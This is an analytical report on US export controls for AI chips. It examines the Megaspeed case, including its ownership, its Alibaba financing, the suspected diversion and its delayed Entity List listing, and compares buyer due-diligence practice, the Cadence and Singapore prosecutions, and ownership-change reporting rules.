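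Aivres, the California server maker with ties to Inspur, exported most of the chips in the newspaper's trade records, so it had the primary duty to apply the headquarters test. Nvidia's opinion of the buyer still mattered, because Megaspeed advertised itself as an official Nvidia cloud partner, and other suppliers may have assumed that Nvidia had vetted it. Aaron Bartnick, a technology security official in the Biden administration, told the newspaper that Megaspeed raised "many red flags", including its ownership claims.

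Nvidia may well have known about Megaspeed's most important Chinese connection from the start. It introduced Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, to Alice Huang in 2022, before the US chip controls began, so that Alibaba could rent computing power from her business, according to a report by The Information relayed in Hindustan Times' *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary over suspected AI chip smuggling links*. The Financial Times reported that Megaspeed later used its relationship with Alibaba to become an official partner. If these reports are right, Nvidia apparently regarded Alibaba as a customer whose business the rules allowed, and looked for Chinese influence only among the shareholders.

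In November 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted to an affair with Alice Huang, who is not related to him. The affair matters because the employees who decided whether Megaspeed was a safe customer ultimately worked for him, though it doesn't establish that he interfered with their decision. Mint's *Nvidia Blackwell's $3.6 billion deals* reports that Nvidia and the US government are investigating whether the relationship helped Megaspeed get chips. Nvidia has also set up a committee to oversee its export compliance.

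### Who paid for the chips?

Megaspeed's total assets rose from $32.9 million in 2023 to almost $3 billion in 2024, and its liabilities rose from $22.9 million to almost $3 billion, according to company filings reported by The Straits Times. The shareholder's equity was about $10 million at the end of 2023, and the company lost $20 million in 2024, so lenders, suppliers or customers must have financed nearly all of the growth. Its auditors gave the accounts clean opinions, but properly recorded debts do not rule out a creditor's influence over the company.

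CNN found signs of Alibaba funding in Singapore corporate records, although Business Today cautions that the available information didn't specify the amount or any ownership stake. Later reports identified the link as Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba-owned Singapore company. On June 18, 2024, Speedmatrix pledged computer equipment, intellectual property and related rights to Apex, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via S’pore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (2026). A trade record dated nine days later shows Aivres shipping Speedmatrix $25.4 million worth of servers with Nvidia H800 chips. The pledge was still active in November 2026.

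Reports differ on whether Apex's money was a loan or a prepayment. *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) describes a loan for which Speedmatrix pledged its entire business. The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* quotes an unnamed person who called the arrangement a prepayment for computing capacity. The person said that Apex paid about $4.2 billion to Megaspeed and other companies, that it took some of their assets as security, and that this was common practice in the industry.

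Under either description, Apex had a claim on the equipment if Speedmatrix broke its contract, and Alibaba held no known shares. Nvidia's statement about shareholders could therefore be true even if Alibaba had far more money at stake than Megaspeed's owner. Transferring the chips to Apex in Malaysia would still have required a license, because Apex has a Chinese parent.

Internal Megaspeed records that Reuters reviewed suggest how large Alibaba's role may have been. Mint describes one entry involving Apex as a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems, and another as a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Both come to about $3.45 million per system, so if the order was close to the full price, the "deposit" probably was too. Alibaba would then have been paying for the machines in advance, a much larger commitment than reserving time on them.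 But these were contract approvals, so some of the systems may never have arrived.

Estimates of Megaspeed's purchases vary widely because they measure different things. The table includes one from C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks.

| Amount | What it measures | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly $2 billion | Speedmatrix's imports of advanced Nvidia products | June 2024 to June 2025 | Malaysian trade records, reported by The New York Times |
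| At least $4.6 billion | Nvidia hardware imported through Megaspeed's affiliates | 2023 to November 2025 | Bloomberg, cited by The Straits Times |
| $4.6 billion | Nvidia hardware imports | 2022 to 2025 | C4ADS, citing press reports |
| $13.3 billion | 110 contract approvals | 2024 and 2025 | Internal records seen by Reuters, cited by Mint |

The first two figures are compatible because Bloomberg counted more companies over a longer period. C4ADS appears to repeat Bloomberg's figure with less precise dates. The $13.3 billion includes services and deposits as well as hardware, and is not an estimate of imports.

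C4ADS also describes a "web of ultimate beneficial owners" behind Megaspeed, with possible but unconfirmed ties to China. The filings name one owner, Tan Yong Pong. Both could be right if other people have control or an interest that the filings don't record.

### Did chips go to China?

The strongest public evidence of diversion is circumstantial. In September 2024 a BIS official visited a Malaysian data center that Megaspeed used and found Nvidia products still in boxes. This worried officials because a smuggler can keep boxed servers on site for an inspection and ship them out afterwards. Bloomberg later found that the amount of hardware Megaspeed had imported did not match its declared data center capacity, according to Tom's Hardware.

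Unfinished buildings could explain both, since an operator that expects shortages may buy servers before it has the space and power to run them. The officials who suspected diversion had no conclusive evidence of it in October 2025. The internal contract records don't identify the final users or show that any hardware went to China.

Nvidia said it had visited Megaspeed's sites several times, most recently that same month, and found no evidence of diversion. It described Megaspeed as running "a small commercial cloud", which seems inconsistent with the company's purchase of about $2 billion of Nvidia technology in a year. A visit can confirm that particular servers are present, but to rule out diversion Nvidia would have had to match the serial numbers of everything delivered. In November 2026 Megaspeed hired an American law firm to take a census of its chips, which could show whether any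 were diverted if the firm publishes enough detail.

The evidence that Megaspeed served Chinese customers is much stronger. *MegaSpeed*, by Nanos, Nishball and Patel, calls Alibaba the company's primary customer, and the Financial Times named Alibaba as a major one. If Alibaba used more than half of the computing power at any Megaspeed site, the suppliers could have violated the headquarters test as BIS now interprets it, even if every server stayed in Malaysia or Indonesia.

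### An ownership check that came too early to be a license condition

The steady shipments to Speedmatrix began in June 2024, seven months after Swiftdata took over. At the time, such sales generally needed a license only if the headquarters test applied. If the sellers concluded that it didn't, BIS could not use the licensing process to ask about Megaspeed's owners or set conditions on the sales.

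A duty to report new shareholders after delivery would apparently not have led to a report either, because Swiftdata was the only shareholder when the first of those chips arrived and still was in November 2026. The one known event after the purchases was Alice Huang's departure, which came after Nvidia had stopped selling.

The failure came earlier, when sellers decided whether the headquarters test applied. They could have seen that something was unusual without a secret register. They could have asked how a company with $33 million in assets would pay for a billion dollars of equipment in three months, why its chief executive had left the board, and where its remaining directors worked. Honest answers might have shown that the sales needed a license, or that the company was a legal business with a Chinese customer that paid in advance. In the second case, the sellers would have had a much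 better basis for going ahead.

If someone in China secretly controlled Swiftdata from the start, the sellers' decision was wrong from the first shipment. That would make the vetting failure more serious, but it still wouldn't be a change of owner after an approval.

### Two investigations

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | The US Commerce Department opens an investigation |
| February 2025 | Singapore police and customs begin their own |
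| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed |
| June 24, 2025 | BIS inspects Megaspeed, and Singapore police interview Alice Huang and impound her passport |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its no-sell list |
| February 26, 2026 | Police return the passport, and she leaves Singapore |
| November 23, 2026 | BIS adds Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List |

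The Justice Department now leads the American investigation, which has become criminal. Singapore is still investigating Megaspeed and six people, none of whom has been in the country since its investigation began.

The US and Singaporean governments don't seem to have worked together closely. Singapore's home ministry says it first learned of American interest in Megaspeed from the June 2025 inspection. People familiar with the American investigation told The New York Times that US officials had shared their concerns with Singapore after visiting the Malaysian data center in September 2024. Both accounts could be true if the officials waited until June 2025 to share those concerns, but that would have been a delay of about nine months.

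Singapore is investigating companies that bought servers and sent them through Singapore to Malaysia. The police want to know whether the servers then went somewhere other than the declared destination, and they need records from suppliers and other countries to find out. The ministry says that Supermicro, an American server maker, gave "limited cooperation", and that US authorities have provided little help despite repeated requests since July 2025.

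Singapore doesn't enforce other countries' export controls, so its prosecutors have to find an offense under local law. In a separate case involving a group called Aperia, the charges are for fraud on server suppliers. Singapore Police Force (2026) says that three people conspired to tell Dell, Super Micro and Asus falsely that an Aperia company would be the end user of their servers. A prosecution like this depends on the buyer having lied, so it is harder to bring when the supplier asked few questions about ownership and end use.

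### Why did the listing take so long?

BIS listed Megaspeed 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed the delay on the Commerce Department, BIS's parent agency, saying other agencies had wanted the listing for months "but Commerce has the pen", according to CBS News' *Trump administration adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist after Jensen Huang scandal*. An interagency committee votes on listings, but BIS writes and publishes them. Senators from both parties have demanded an explanation, and House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia influenced the department's handling of the case.

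Megaspeed knew about the investigation from June 2025, when BIS inspected it and interviewed its chief executive, so a wish to avoid alerting a suspect can't explain much of this delay. Nvidia's no-sell decision is a better justification, because it cut off direct sales from the most important supplier, but a company's private list doesn't bind independent resellers. Trade records show an Nvidia baseboard, a part that holds several AI chips, reaching Speedmatrix in November 2025. A single baseboard could easily have been for a repair, but if it was subject to the EAR, an Entity List entry would have required its supplier to get a license.

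According to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026), Commerce had not added anyone to the Entity List since October 2025, about when the trade truce with China began. The United States had also held off listing other Chinese companies, including the AI developer DeepSeek. A general reluctance to upset Beijing therefore probably explains much of the delay in listing Megaspeed, though it doesn't rule out special treatment for a large Nvidia customer. The listing came two weeks after the affair became public, which suggests that political pressure finally led the department to act.

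### Seven names, and several that are missing

The Entity List notice, Federal Register document 2026-23999, took effect on November 23, 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist*, BIS listed the seven companies because of the "significant risk" of their "being or becoming involved" in diversion. BIS did not find in the notice that Megaspeed had diverted chips. Exporting anything subject to the EAR to the seven companies now requires a license, and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial. Shipments already on their way have until December 23 to arrive under the old terms.

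Besides Megaspeed, BIS listed its owner Swiftdata, Alibaba's subsidiary Apex, and four companies in the Megaspeed group: Speedmatrix, MSFusion, Megaspeed (Thailand) and PT Megaspeed International. Alibaba called the listing of Apex "erroneous" and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips.

Megaspeed's 2024 accounts listed seven subsidiaries, so BIS appears to have left out three: Megaspeed International Sdn Bhd in Malaysia, one company in Australia and one in the United States. Press reports put PT Megaspeed International in Malaysia, but "PT" is the usual prefix for an Indonesian company, and Megaspeed's accounts list a PT Megaspeed International Indonesia. A seller should check the addresses in the notice before deciding which company it covers.

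The missing subsidiaries matter because, while the Affiliates Rule is suspended, an Entity List entry doesn't automatically cover legally separate subsidiaries, including any that Megaspeed sets up later. A seller still needs a license to sell to Megaspeed itself, and it can't knowingly use a subsidiary as a front to get around that requirement.

In Malaysia the gap is small for advanced chips, because selling them there has generally required a license since November 19, whoever owns the buyer. The gap is larger in Australia, where no such general requirement applies. If Swiftdata's headquarters really is in Singapore, the headquarters test wouldn't stop a sale to the Australian subsidiary either.

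If the Affiliates Rule returns in January, it should cover the unnamed Malaysian and Australian subsidiaries. It would not cover the American one, because it applies only to foreign companies. It also would not cover Alibaba, because restrictions pass from a listed company to the companies it owns, not to its parent. Tan Yong Pong isn't among the seven names, so the rule would cover a new company he owned through Swiftdata but not one he owned directly.

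Another dispute concerns chips made abroad. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, objected that BIS had left out "Footnote 4", a designation that extends an Entity List entry to more foreign-made goods. He argued that the listing would therefore barely affect Megaspeed's access to Nvidia chips, most of which are made in Taiwan. But according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, a separate rule already brings advanced AI chips under US controls wherever they are made. That seems right, so the omission matters mainly for less powerful foreign-made chips.

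## How can sellers and officials detect a change of owner?

A seller has its best chance of noticing a new owner just before a shipment, when it can still ask for documents and hold back the chips. After delivery, detection is mainly up to officials, who can inspect sites and demand records but have few people to do it. In the two prosecutions described below, share registers would have exposed only a small part of the alleged deception. The better clues were a street address that didn't exist, staff who worked for two supposedly separate customers, and an anonymous tip.

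### What counts as knowing

Under the EAR, a seller's knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that something is true. BIS can infer that awareness if the seller consciously disregards facts or deliberately avoids them, according to the definition quoted in its *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems*, a case against an American chip-design software company. NYU's *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (2025) reports that this wording has been in the EAR since 1996 but that BIS now uses it more aggressively, with recent settlements based on what exporters had reason to know and not just on what they actually knew.

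A seller must investigate when there is a red flag, a fact that suggests an improper end use or end user. BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732* gives 29 examples, including the suspended Red Flag 29, and a procedure for handling them. The seller can generally rely on what its customer tells it unless there is a red flag, in which case it has to ask about the problem and then reconsider everything it has learned. It can ship if the answers explain the problem. Otherwise, it should drop the sale or send BIS the information, usually in a license application, and wait.

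Several of these examples concern ownership. One is uncertainty about who will ultimately own or use the goods, which BIS says a seller would typically know for items such as advanced computing items. Another is a new customer whose senior managers overlap with those of a company on the Entity List. A third is a new customer who asks for an item the seller designed for a customer BIS has since listed.

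What one employee knows can count as the company's knowledge. If a company tells its salespeople not to discuss end users with customers, BIS will usually treat that as a reason for a larger penalty. But a seller that sees no sign that a buyer's owner has changed has no general duty to ask again. A competitor that rechecks its customers every quarter is more likely to find a problem, which it must then resolve, perhaps by losing the sale. The red flag about uncertain owners reduces this unfairness to careful sellers of AI chips, but BIS doesn't specify how long a seller can rely on a buyer's answer before the owner counts as uncertain again.

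BIS can impose a civil penalty for an unlicensed export even if the exporter made an honest mistake, but a criminal conviction requires proof that the violation was willful. In three of the 61 charges against Cadence, BIS didn't allege that the company knew of the violation. Gaps in Cadence's systems had let Huawei and two other listed companies keep downloading software.

Advanced chips going to Malaysia now generally need a license, so a seller that ships them without one can't defend itself by saying it didn't know who owned the buyer. It is less clear whether that defense would work in countries where only the headquarters test applies, because BIS moved that test to a part of the rules where license requirements often apply regardless of what the seller knows.

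The maximum civil penalty for each violation is the greater of about $375,000 (as of 2025) or twice the value of the transaction. A willful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. BIS can also bar a company from exporting. Combined civil and criminal penalties rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, according to Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era*. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* warns that pending bills could raise fines further.

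BIS generally has five years to bring a case. In February 2026, its head of enforcement asked Congress for ten, according to Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*. The extra time would matter in cases involving hidden owners, who may take years to identify.

### Checking a buyer from first inquiry to last shipment

DataCo's order for 4,000 H100s is split evenly between deliveries in June and October. Suppose the two Malaysian engineers own HoldCo when the seller first asks in January, and Tan takes over their shares as the Fund's nominee in August.

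In January the seller should ask what DataCo wants the chips for and whether it has the building, power and customers to use them. It should then get a signed and dated ownership declaration. If the seller asks only for shareholders above 25%, DataCo can just answer "HoldCo". The seller should therefore ask for every company and person up the chain, where each company's managers work, who can appoint directors, who has options, convertible loans or pledged shares, and whether anyone holds shares for someone else. People can still lie in the declaration, but prosecutors can bring charges over a written lie.

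The seller should get register extracts directly from the registrar, not from DataCo, and should order past filings as well as the current extract. After August, a current extract for HoldCo contains only Tan's name. The older filings show that Tan has just replaced two engineers who had told the seller they owned the business.

Audited accounts can reveal forms of control that a share register can't. International accounting standards, which Singapore and Malaysia largely follow, require a company to name its parent and its ultimate controlling party, even if that party is a minority shareholder. The accounts also describe loans, pledges and dealings with related companies, which can identify someone who could take over later. But auditors may miss an owner whom the company conceals, and the accounts are usually months old.

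The seller can also check where the payment comes from. If the money for the October delivery comes from a company that DataCo has never mentioned, the seller should find out who owns that company and what it gets in return. The company may be a customer paying in advance, which is common, or it may be the new owner.

The seller can require DataCo, in the contract, to give notice before any change of control, and define control to include votes, board appointments, options and a lender's seizure of pledged shares. The clause should cover every company above DataCo, and those companies should sign it too, because DataCo's managers may never hear that someone has sold the Fund. The seller can also make each delivery conditional on a new ownership certificate, and reserve the right to stop a shipment if the answers about ownership are incomplete. Without that right, a seller that suspects a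 change of owner but can't prove it may have to choose between breaking the contract and risking an export violation.

These terms become much harder to enforce after October. The seller can still withhold repairs, spare parts and software updates, which matter for servers that will run for years, but DataCo may be able to get them elsewhere. Suing a Malaysian company for breaking a promise to give notice would be slow, and the damages would be hard to prove.

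**Repeat screening.** Many companies check their customers' names against US lists every day. This is cheap and would catch a customer that BIS adds to the Entity List, but it wouldn't catch the sale of HoldCo, because DataCo's name stays the same and the Fund isn't on a list. To detect the sale, the seller needs new documents. If it gets them every 90 days, it will learn of a change 45 days late on average, assuming the documents show it. Checking just before each delivery works better and requires only two extra checks for DataCo.

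Some events justify an extra check at any time, such as new directors, a new bank account, a different email domain or a request to change the delivery address.

| Repeat check | What it could reveal | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| New register extract | The sale of HoldCo | A sale of the Fund, or a change in whose orders Tan follows |
| New ownership certificate | Any change that the signer knows about and admits | Changes that the signer conceals or hasn't heard about |
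| Latest accounts | A new parent, a pledge or a large loan | Anything after the date of the accounts |
| Payment details | A new source of money | An owner who pays through DataCo's usual account |
| Visit or call with managers | Who gives the orders | An owner who stays in the background |

Sellers now have to make these judgments with less official help. Powers (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, says the Commerce Department is emphasizing enforcement and engaging less with industry. Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* cites reports that BIS told its licensing staff not to discuss cases informally with applicants. This is unfortunate because BIS hasn't defined "headquarters", and a short conversation could settle many doubtful cases.

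### What officials can add

BIS's main tool abroad is the end-use check, in which an officer visits a foreign company to confirm that it is real and that the goods are where they should be. BIS completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*. Of these, 54 took place before BIS decided on a license, and 1,786, or 97%, took place after shipment.

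Export control officers at US embassies and consulates did about 88% of the checks. BIS has 25 of these officers. If it had the same number that year, each made about 65 visits. In April 2026 BIS asked Congress for $450 million for fiscal 2027, up from $235 million in 2026, including enough to have more than 65 officers abroad. At the same pace, they could make about 4,200 checks a year, across every kind of controlled good. BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that investigators had more cases and leads than they could handle.

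An inspection can reveal who is in charge of a company, though counting its servers won't necessarily show who owns them. The Straits Times reports that Alice Huang was there when BIS inspected Megaspeed in June 2025. She had left Megaspeed's board 19 months earlier. Officers could learn more by also asking to see the shareholders' agreement and the main loan contracts.

A dishonest company can prepare for a visit. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two other men with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of AI technology to China. The men allegedly forged documents and staged fake equipment to pass inventory audits, according to The Straits Times' *What is Super Micro, the firm named in Singapore’s AI chips probe?*. Prosecutors did not charge Super Micro. MLex's *Supermicro consultant pleads guilty in US* reports that a consultant to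 the company has pleaded guilty to his part in the scheme.

Foreign governments can also block visits, as China had often done before BIS adopted a policy on this in October 2022. Under the policy, if a government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS starts to put the company on its Unverified List, which restricts sales to the company. After another 60 days, BIS starts to move it to the Entity List. This gives the company a reason to press its government to allow the visit.

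**Sales and trade records.** Total sales by country are a poor guide to who has the chips. Singapore accounted for 18% of Nvidia's revenue in one fiscal year, according to Reuters' *Singapore charges one more individual with AI chip fraud*, but a Singapore minister said goods physically delivered there made up less than 1%. Nvidia now sorts its revenue by where customers have their headquarters. This may be more useful for export controls, but Nvidia has to decide where each headquarters is, which is in dispute for a company like Megaspeed.

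Individual invoices and customs records are better, and officials can demand them. These records can show that a company has imported far more servers than its buildings can hold, or that it is sending them on to someone else. But nothing crosses a border when someone sells HoldCo, so the sale leaves no customs record.

**Intelligence and tips.** Intelligence agencies may be able to learn whose instructions a director follows, which no seller could find out from documents. BIS can use such information without publishing it by writing privately to a seller that a particular customer now needs a license. People inside the buyer may know even more. CNA's *Probe on Nvidia exports* reports that Singapore's server investigation began with an anonymous tip, not a foreign government's request. BIS can listen at no cost to an employee who has noticed a new boss in Shanghai, though a disgruntled employee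 may be wrong.

**Host governments.** Singapore's police can search offices, freeze money and question directors in Singapore, which US officials can't do. The police searched 22 locations on February 26, 2025. But the servers came from American suppliers and left for Malaysia, and the home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, said Singapore had "no visibility beyond our borders". The US and Singapore governments discussed Megaspeed in Washington in November 2026 and agreed to keep talking, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case*. They didn't announce any arrangement for sharing records.

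### Cadence and the customer at 54 Beiya Road

Cadence, based in San Jose, sells software and hardware for designing chips. In February 2015 BIS put China's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) on the Entity List because it had used American parts in supercomputers that BIS believed supported nuclear weapons work. Cadence's export control officer warned staff by email the same day that sales to NUDT would need a license, according to the Justice Department's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*. But Cadence's Chinese subsidiary kept supplying a customer called Central South CAD Center, which was NUDT under another name.

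Cadence had plenty of clues linking the center to the university. Its database put the center at 54 Beiya Road in Changsha. No such address exists, but 54 Deya Road is on the university's campus. Employees' letters inviting the center's staff to training abroad named the university and said it would pay. Technicians installed the equipment on campus, and one of them called it a "military based campus". In May 2015 the head of sales in China told colleagues to use the center's name in English and the university's only in Chinese characters, because the subject was "too sensitive".

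Cadence's finance staff outside China also had reason to wonder about the customer. In April 2020 a credit manager reported finding almost nothing about it online and no entry for it with two major credit-information companies. Cadence had been reviewing the customer's credit since 2011 without ever seeing its finances. A finance executive suggested relying on the customer's payment history, and Cadence exported another $15.6 million of goods to it. In January 2019 Cadence had also asked the center for a letter confirming that no prohibited user was involved. A front company can lie in such a letter, so it is a weak check unless someone compares it with other evidence.

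Cadence's American lawyers found the connection in September 2020, while doing extra checks because of a rule change, and stopped the sales. BIS counted 56 unlicensed transactions worth about $45.3 million, while the Justice Department counted at least 59 exports.

Cadence then let the center hand over its contracts to Phytium, a Chinese chip designer. Cadence first confirmed that Phytium was legally separate from the university, according to the Justice Department's *United States of America v. Cadence Design Systems, Inc*. But Cadence employees knew that Phytium shared staff with the center, and one described the two as "the same customer". Cadence transferred software and chip designs to Phytium until February 2021 and put the company on hold on March 31, eight days before BIS listed it.

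Ownership data would have helped only a little with the original customer. There may have been no share register to search, because the center wasn't a subsidiary with a hidden parent. Failing to find one would still have been useful, because a customer that buys tens of millions of dollars' worth of equipment should have some record of its existence. With Phytium, a company search could mislead, because it confirmed a real legal separation but didn't show the shared staff. BIS's current red flags about overlapping managers and inherited orders fit this handover very closely.

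Cadence mostly needed to put together what its own employees already knew, but some of them hid it from the compliance staff, and salespeople earned commissions for meeting their targets. BIS was no quicker to act. It first warned Cadence in writing about the center in November 2021, 14 months after Cadence had stopped selling to the center, and added the center's name to the Entity List in June 2022.

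In July 2025 Cadence agreed to plead guilty to conspiracy. It had not disclosed the violations voluntarily and received only partial credit for cooperating. *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note in Cadence's accounts, records net payments of $140.6 million in fiscal 2025 and continuing audit and compliance duties. The plea agreement needed a judge's approval. The Justice Department's case page, *United States v. Cadence Design Systems, Inc* (2025), updated in September 2025, describes the agreement but does not mention a sentence.

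### Singapore's server prosecution

In Singapore's case against the Aperia group, the alleged false statements to server suppliers date from November 2023 to February 2025. Police investigated 22 people and companies, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud* (2026). They have charged five people and six companies, and no court has yet ruled on the allegations.

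Prosecutors brought the latest charges on November 13, 2026. They allege that two other companies, Superphi and NJ Global Financial, acquired 917 of the servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions, as AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) reports. Shi Bingzhe was a director of Superphi and chief operating officer of NJ Global Financial. He faces 41 charges of consenting to money laundering by the two companies, according to CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy* (2026). Prosecutors treat the servers as the proceeds of Aperia's alleged fraud. Fakti.bg's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore* values the servers at over US$100 million and reports that the next hearing for Shi and the two companies is on January 4, 2027.

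The alleged lie was about who would use the servers, so knowing Aperia's owners would have done little to help a supplier detect it. An accurate list of Aperia's shareholders wouldn't have included Superphi or NJ Global Financial unless they had bought shares. A visit to Aperia's data center a few weeks after delivery, with a list of serial numbers, would have been a much better test.

A smaller part of the case does involve hidden control. Li Ming, a Chinese national, allegedly told Super Micro in November 2023 that he was an employee of a company called Luxuriate Your Life, which would keep the servers and lease them to others. The Singapore Police Force says he controlled the company (*Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges*, 2026). If the company had truthfully named him in Singapore's closed register of controllers, that entry would have contradicted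 his account. Super Micro could have asked the company for a copy.

Despite its name, the company wouldn't have looked absurd in an ordinary search. AsiaOne's *Alleged fraud involving Nvidia chips* found that it had existed since January 2021 and that its old website mentioned data centers and computing equipment. Discovering that Li controlled the company wouldn't have shown Super Micro where the servers were going. In March 2025 Singapore's government didn't know whether they had stayed in Malaysia.

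Super Micro told a foreign news outlet in November 2026 that it had engaged with every request from Singapore's authorities, who describe its cooperation as limited. It also denied that Megaspeed had ever been its customer.

### Where the inquiry stops

Nvidia may sell chips to a server maker, which sells servers to a distributor, which sells them to the company that runs them. Each seller usually knows only its own customer. A distributor also has a legitimate reason to keep its customers' names secret, because the server maker might otherwise sell to them directly. If HoldCo changes hands, the distributor may find out, but the companies with the largest compliance departments, which are further up the chain, may not. Those companies can require the distributor to collect ownership documents and either pass them up the chain or, to keep its customers confidential, send them directly to BIS.

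As a nominee, Tan can answer many questions truthfully without revealing the Fund. For example, HoldCo's registered shareholder is Tan, its headquarters is in Singapore, and no Chinese company appears in its register. The seller should ask who paid for the shares, who receives the dividends, whose instructions Tan follows and who can replace Tan. Tan then has to disclose the Fund, refuse to answer or lie. A refusal doesn't prove that the owner is Chinese, since people also use nominees for privacy, but it leaves the seller with an unresolved red flag.

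Sellers and officials who trace a buyer's ownership to mainland China may find very little. China has a public company register, but in 2023 Chinese data services such as Wind and Qichacha limited foreign users' access to information, including about shareholders. Investigating in person can be dangerous. In March 2023 police raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American firm that checks companies' backgrounds, and detained five Chinese employees. The authorities later fined the firm about $1.5 million for conducting surveys without approval. A revised counter-espionage law took effect that July and covers documents and data related to national security, a category broad enough to worry anyone researching a company's military ties.

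Chinese companies also take a risk if they cooperate with foreign officials. The Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, forbids them to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without government approval. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of June 2021 forbids people to help carry out foreign measures that China considers discriminatory, and lets the injured party sue. Answering a private seller's ownership form doesn't obviously break the Data Security Law, because the seller isn't a law enforcement agency. But a Chinese parent company that knows the form will go to BIS has good reason to consult its lawyers before signing. Silence from such a company isn't proof of guilt, though the seller may still be unable to ship.

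### What a chip's location can and can't prove

A location check can show that a chip is still roughly where it should be. In one design, a trusted computer in Singapore sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key and returns it, and the computer times the exchange. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the round trip was at most 3,000 kilometers, so the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometers away. That rules out Hainan, in the far south of China, which is nearly 2,000 kilometers from Singapore.

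Network delays can only make a chip seem farther away, so a slow connection can't make a chip in Shanghai appear to be in Malaysia. Someone who copied the secret key could have another machine answer from nearby, so the method depends on keeping the key safe inside the chip. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had developed optional software that lets customers track where their chips are.

Location checks don't reveal who owns DataCo. If Lin buys HoldCo, the chips keep sending the same replies from the same building, so the checks would help only if the new owner moved the machines. The replies also don't show whether the person using the chips is in Kuala Lumpur or Shanghai. But if the checks worked reliably, BIS's few officers abroad could spend less of each visit counting servers and more finding out who controls them.

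## Should chip buyers have to report every change of owner?

Companies that buy large numbers of AI chips should probably have to report any new owner who gains control, a board seat or a veto. Requiring them to report every sale of shares would produce far more reports than BIS could read. American regulators already track the owners of arms exporters, defense contractors, broadcasters and nuclear plants. AI chips are harder to cover because the buyer is usually foreign and needs no continuing permission to run its chips. BIS's rules included a similar reporting duty for one class of data centers for 22 months, until BIS deleted it in November 2026.

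### Four systems that follow ownership after approval

The arms export rule is section 122.4 of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which FindLaw reproduces as of January 2025. The duties of companies with security clearances are in eCFR's *Reporting requirements*. The Communications Act of 1934 sets the duties of broadcasters and telephone carriers, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 sets those of reactor owners.

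| System | What triggers the duty | Deadline | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms export registration | A planned sale of ownership or control to a foreign person | Notice at least 60 days before | Penalties, and after a merger any license the company fails to list becomes invalid |
| | Other changes in owners, directors or senior officers | Notice within five days after | The same |
| Company security clearance | A change of ownership or control, a material change in foreign interests, or talks that may lead to foreign control | No fixed number of days | Loss of the clearance |
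| Broadcast and telecom licenses | A transfer of control, direct or indirect | Consent before the transfer | Fines or loss of the license |
| Nuclear reactor licenses | A direct or indirect transfer of the license through a change of control | Written consent before the transfer | Fines, orders or loss of the license |

The 60-day notice for arms companies gives the State Department time to work out whether the sale would pass weapons or technical data to foreigners in a way that needs separate approval. The notice itself isn't a request for permission. The regulations presume foreign control once foreigners hold 25% of a company's votes, unless a single American holds at least as many, so the sale of a stake well below a majority can require notice.

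A company with a security clearance may have to report talks that could reasonably lead to foreign control, even before it has agreed to anything. The test of control in eCFR's *Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)* is whether a foreign interest has the power to direct or decide the company's affairs in ways that could expose classified information or harm its work on a contract. The test sets no ownership percentage. According to the Department of Defense's *SF 328 Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests* (2026), a company must keep its answers on the form accurate to keep its clearance.

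That form requires a company to identify the entire ownership and control structure above any entity that holds 5% or more of it (Holland & Knight, 2025). The 2025 version requires more detail about investment funds, joint ventures and foreign debt (Debevoise, 2025). A similar form would have worked better for Megaspeed than a question about shareholders, because Alibaba's known connection to the company was a claim on a subsidiary's equipment.

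The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters and telephone carriers, has to consent before control of a licensed company changes hands. Under its rule for international carriers, as it stood in 2025, any change that takes an owner's stake across 50% in either direction counts as a transfer of control. The carrier needs consent beforehand if someone else actually gains control, but only has to notify the FCC within 30 days afterwards if the same people stay in charge. A carrier whose main owner fell from 50% to 49.5% would therefore have to tell the FCC whether or not actual control had changed. Under the Affiliates Rule, the same drop could free a company from the rule's restrictions without anyone being told.

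In 2009 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) let Électricité de France, the French state utility, buy 49.99% of an American nuclear company, on conditions meant to keep decisions about safety and security in American hands. The NRC also has a sensible rule for lenders: they can take a mortgage over a reactor without asking the NRC, but they can't take possession of it until they or someone else holds a license to do so.

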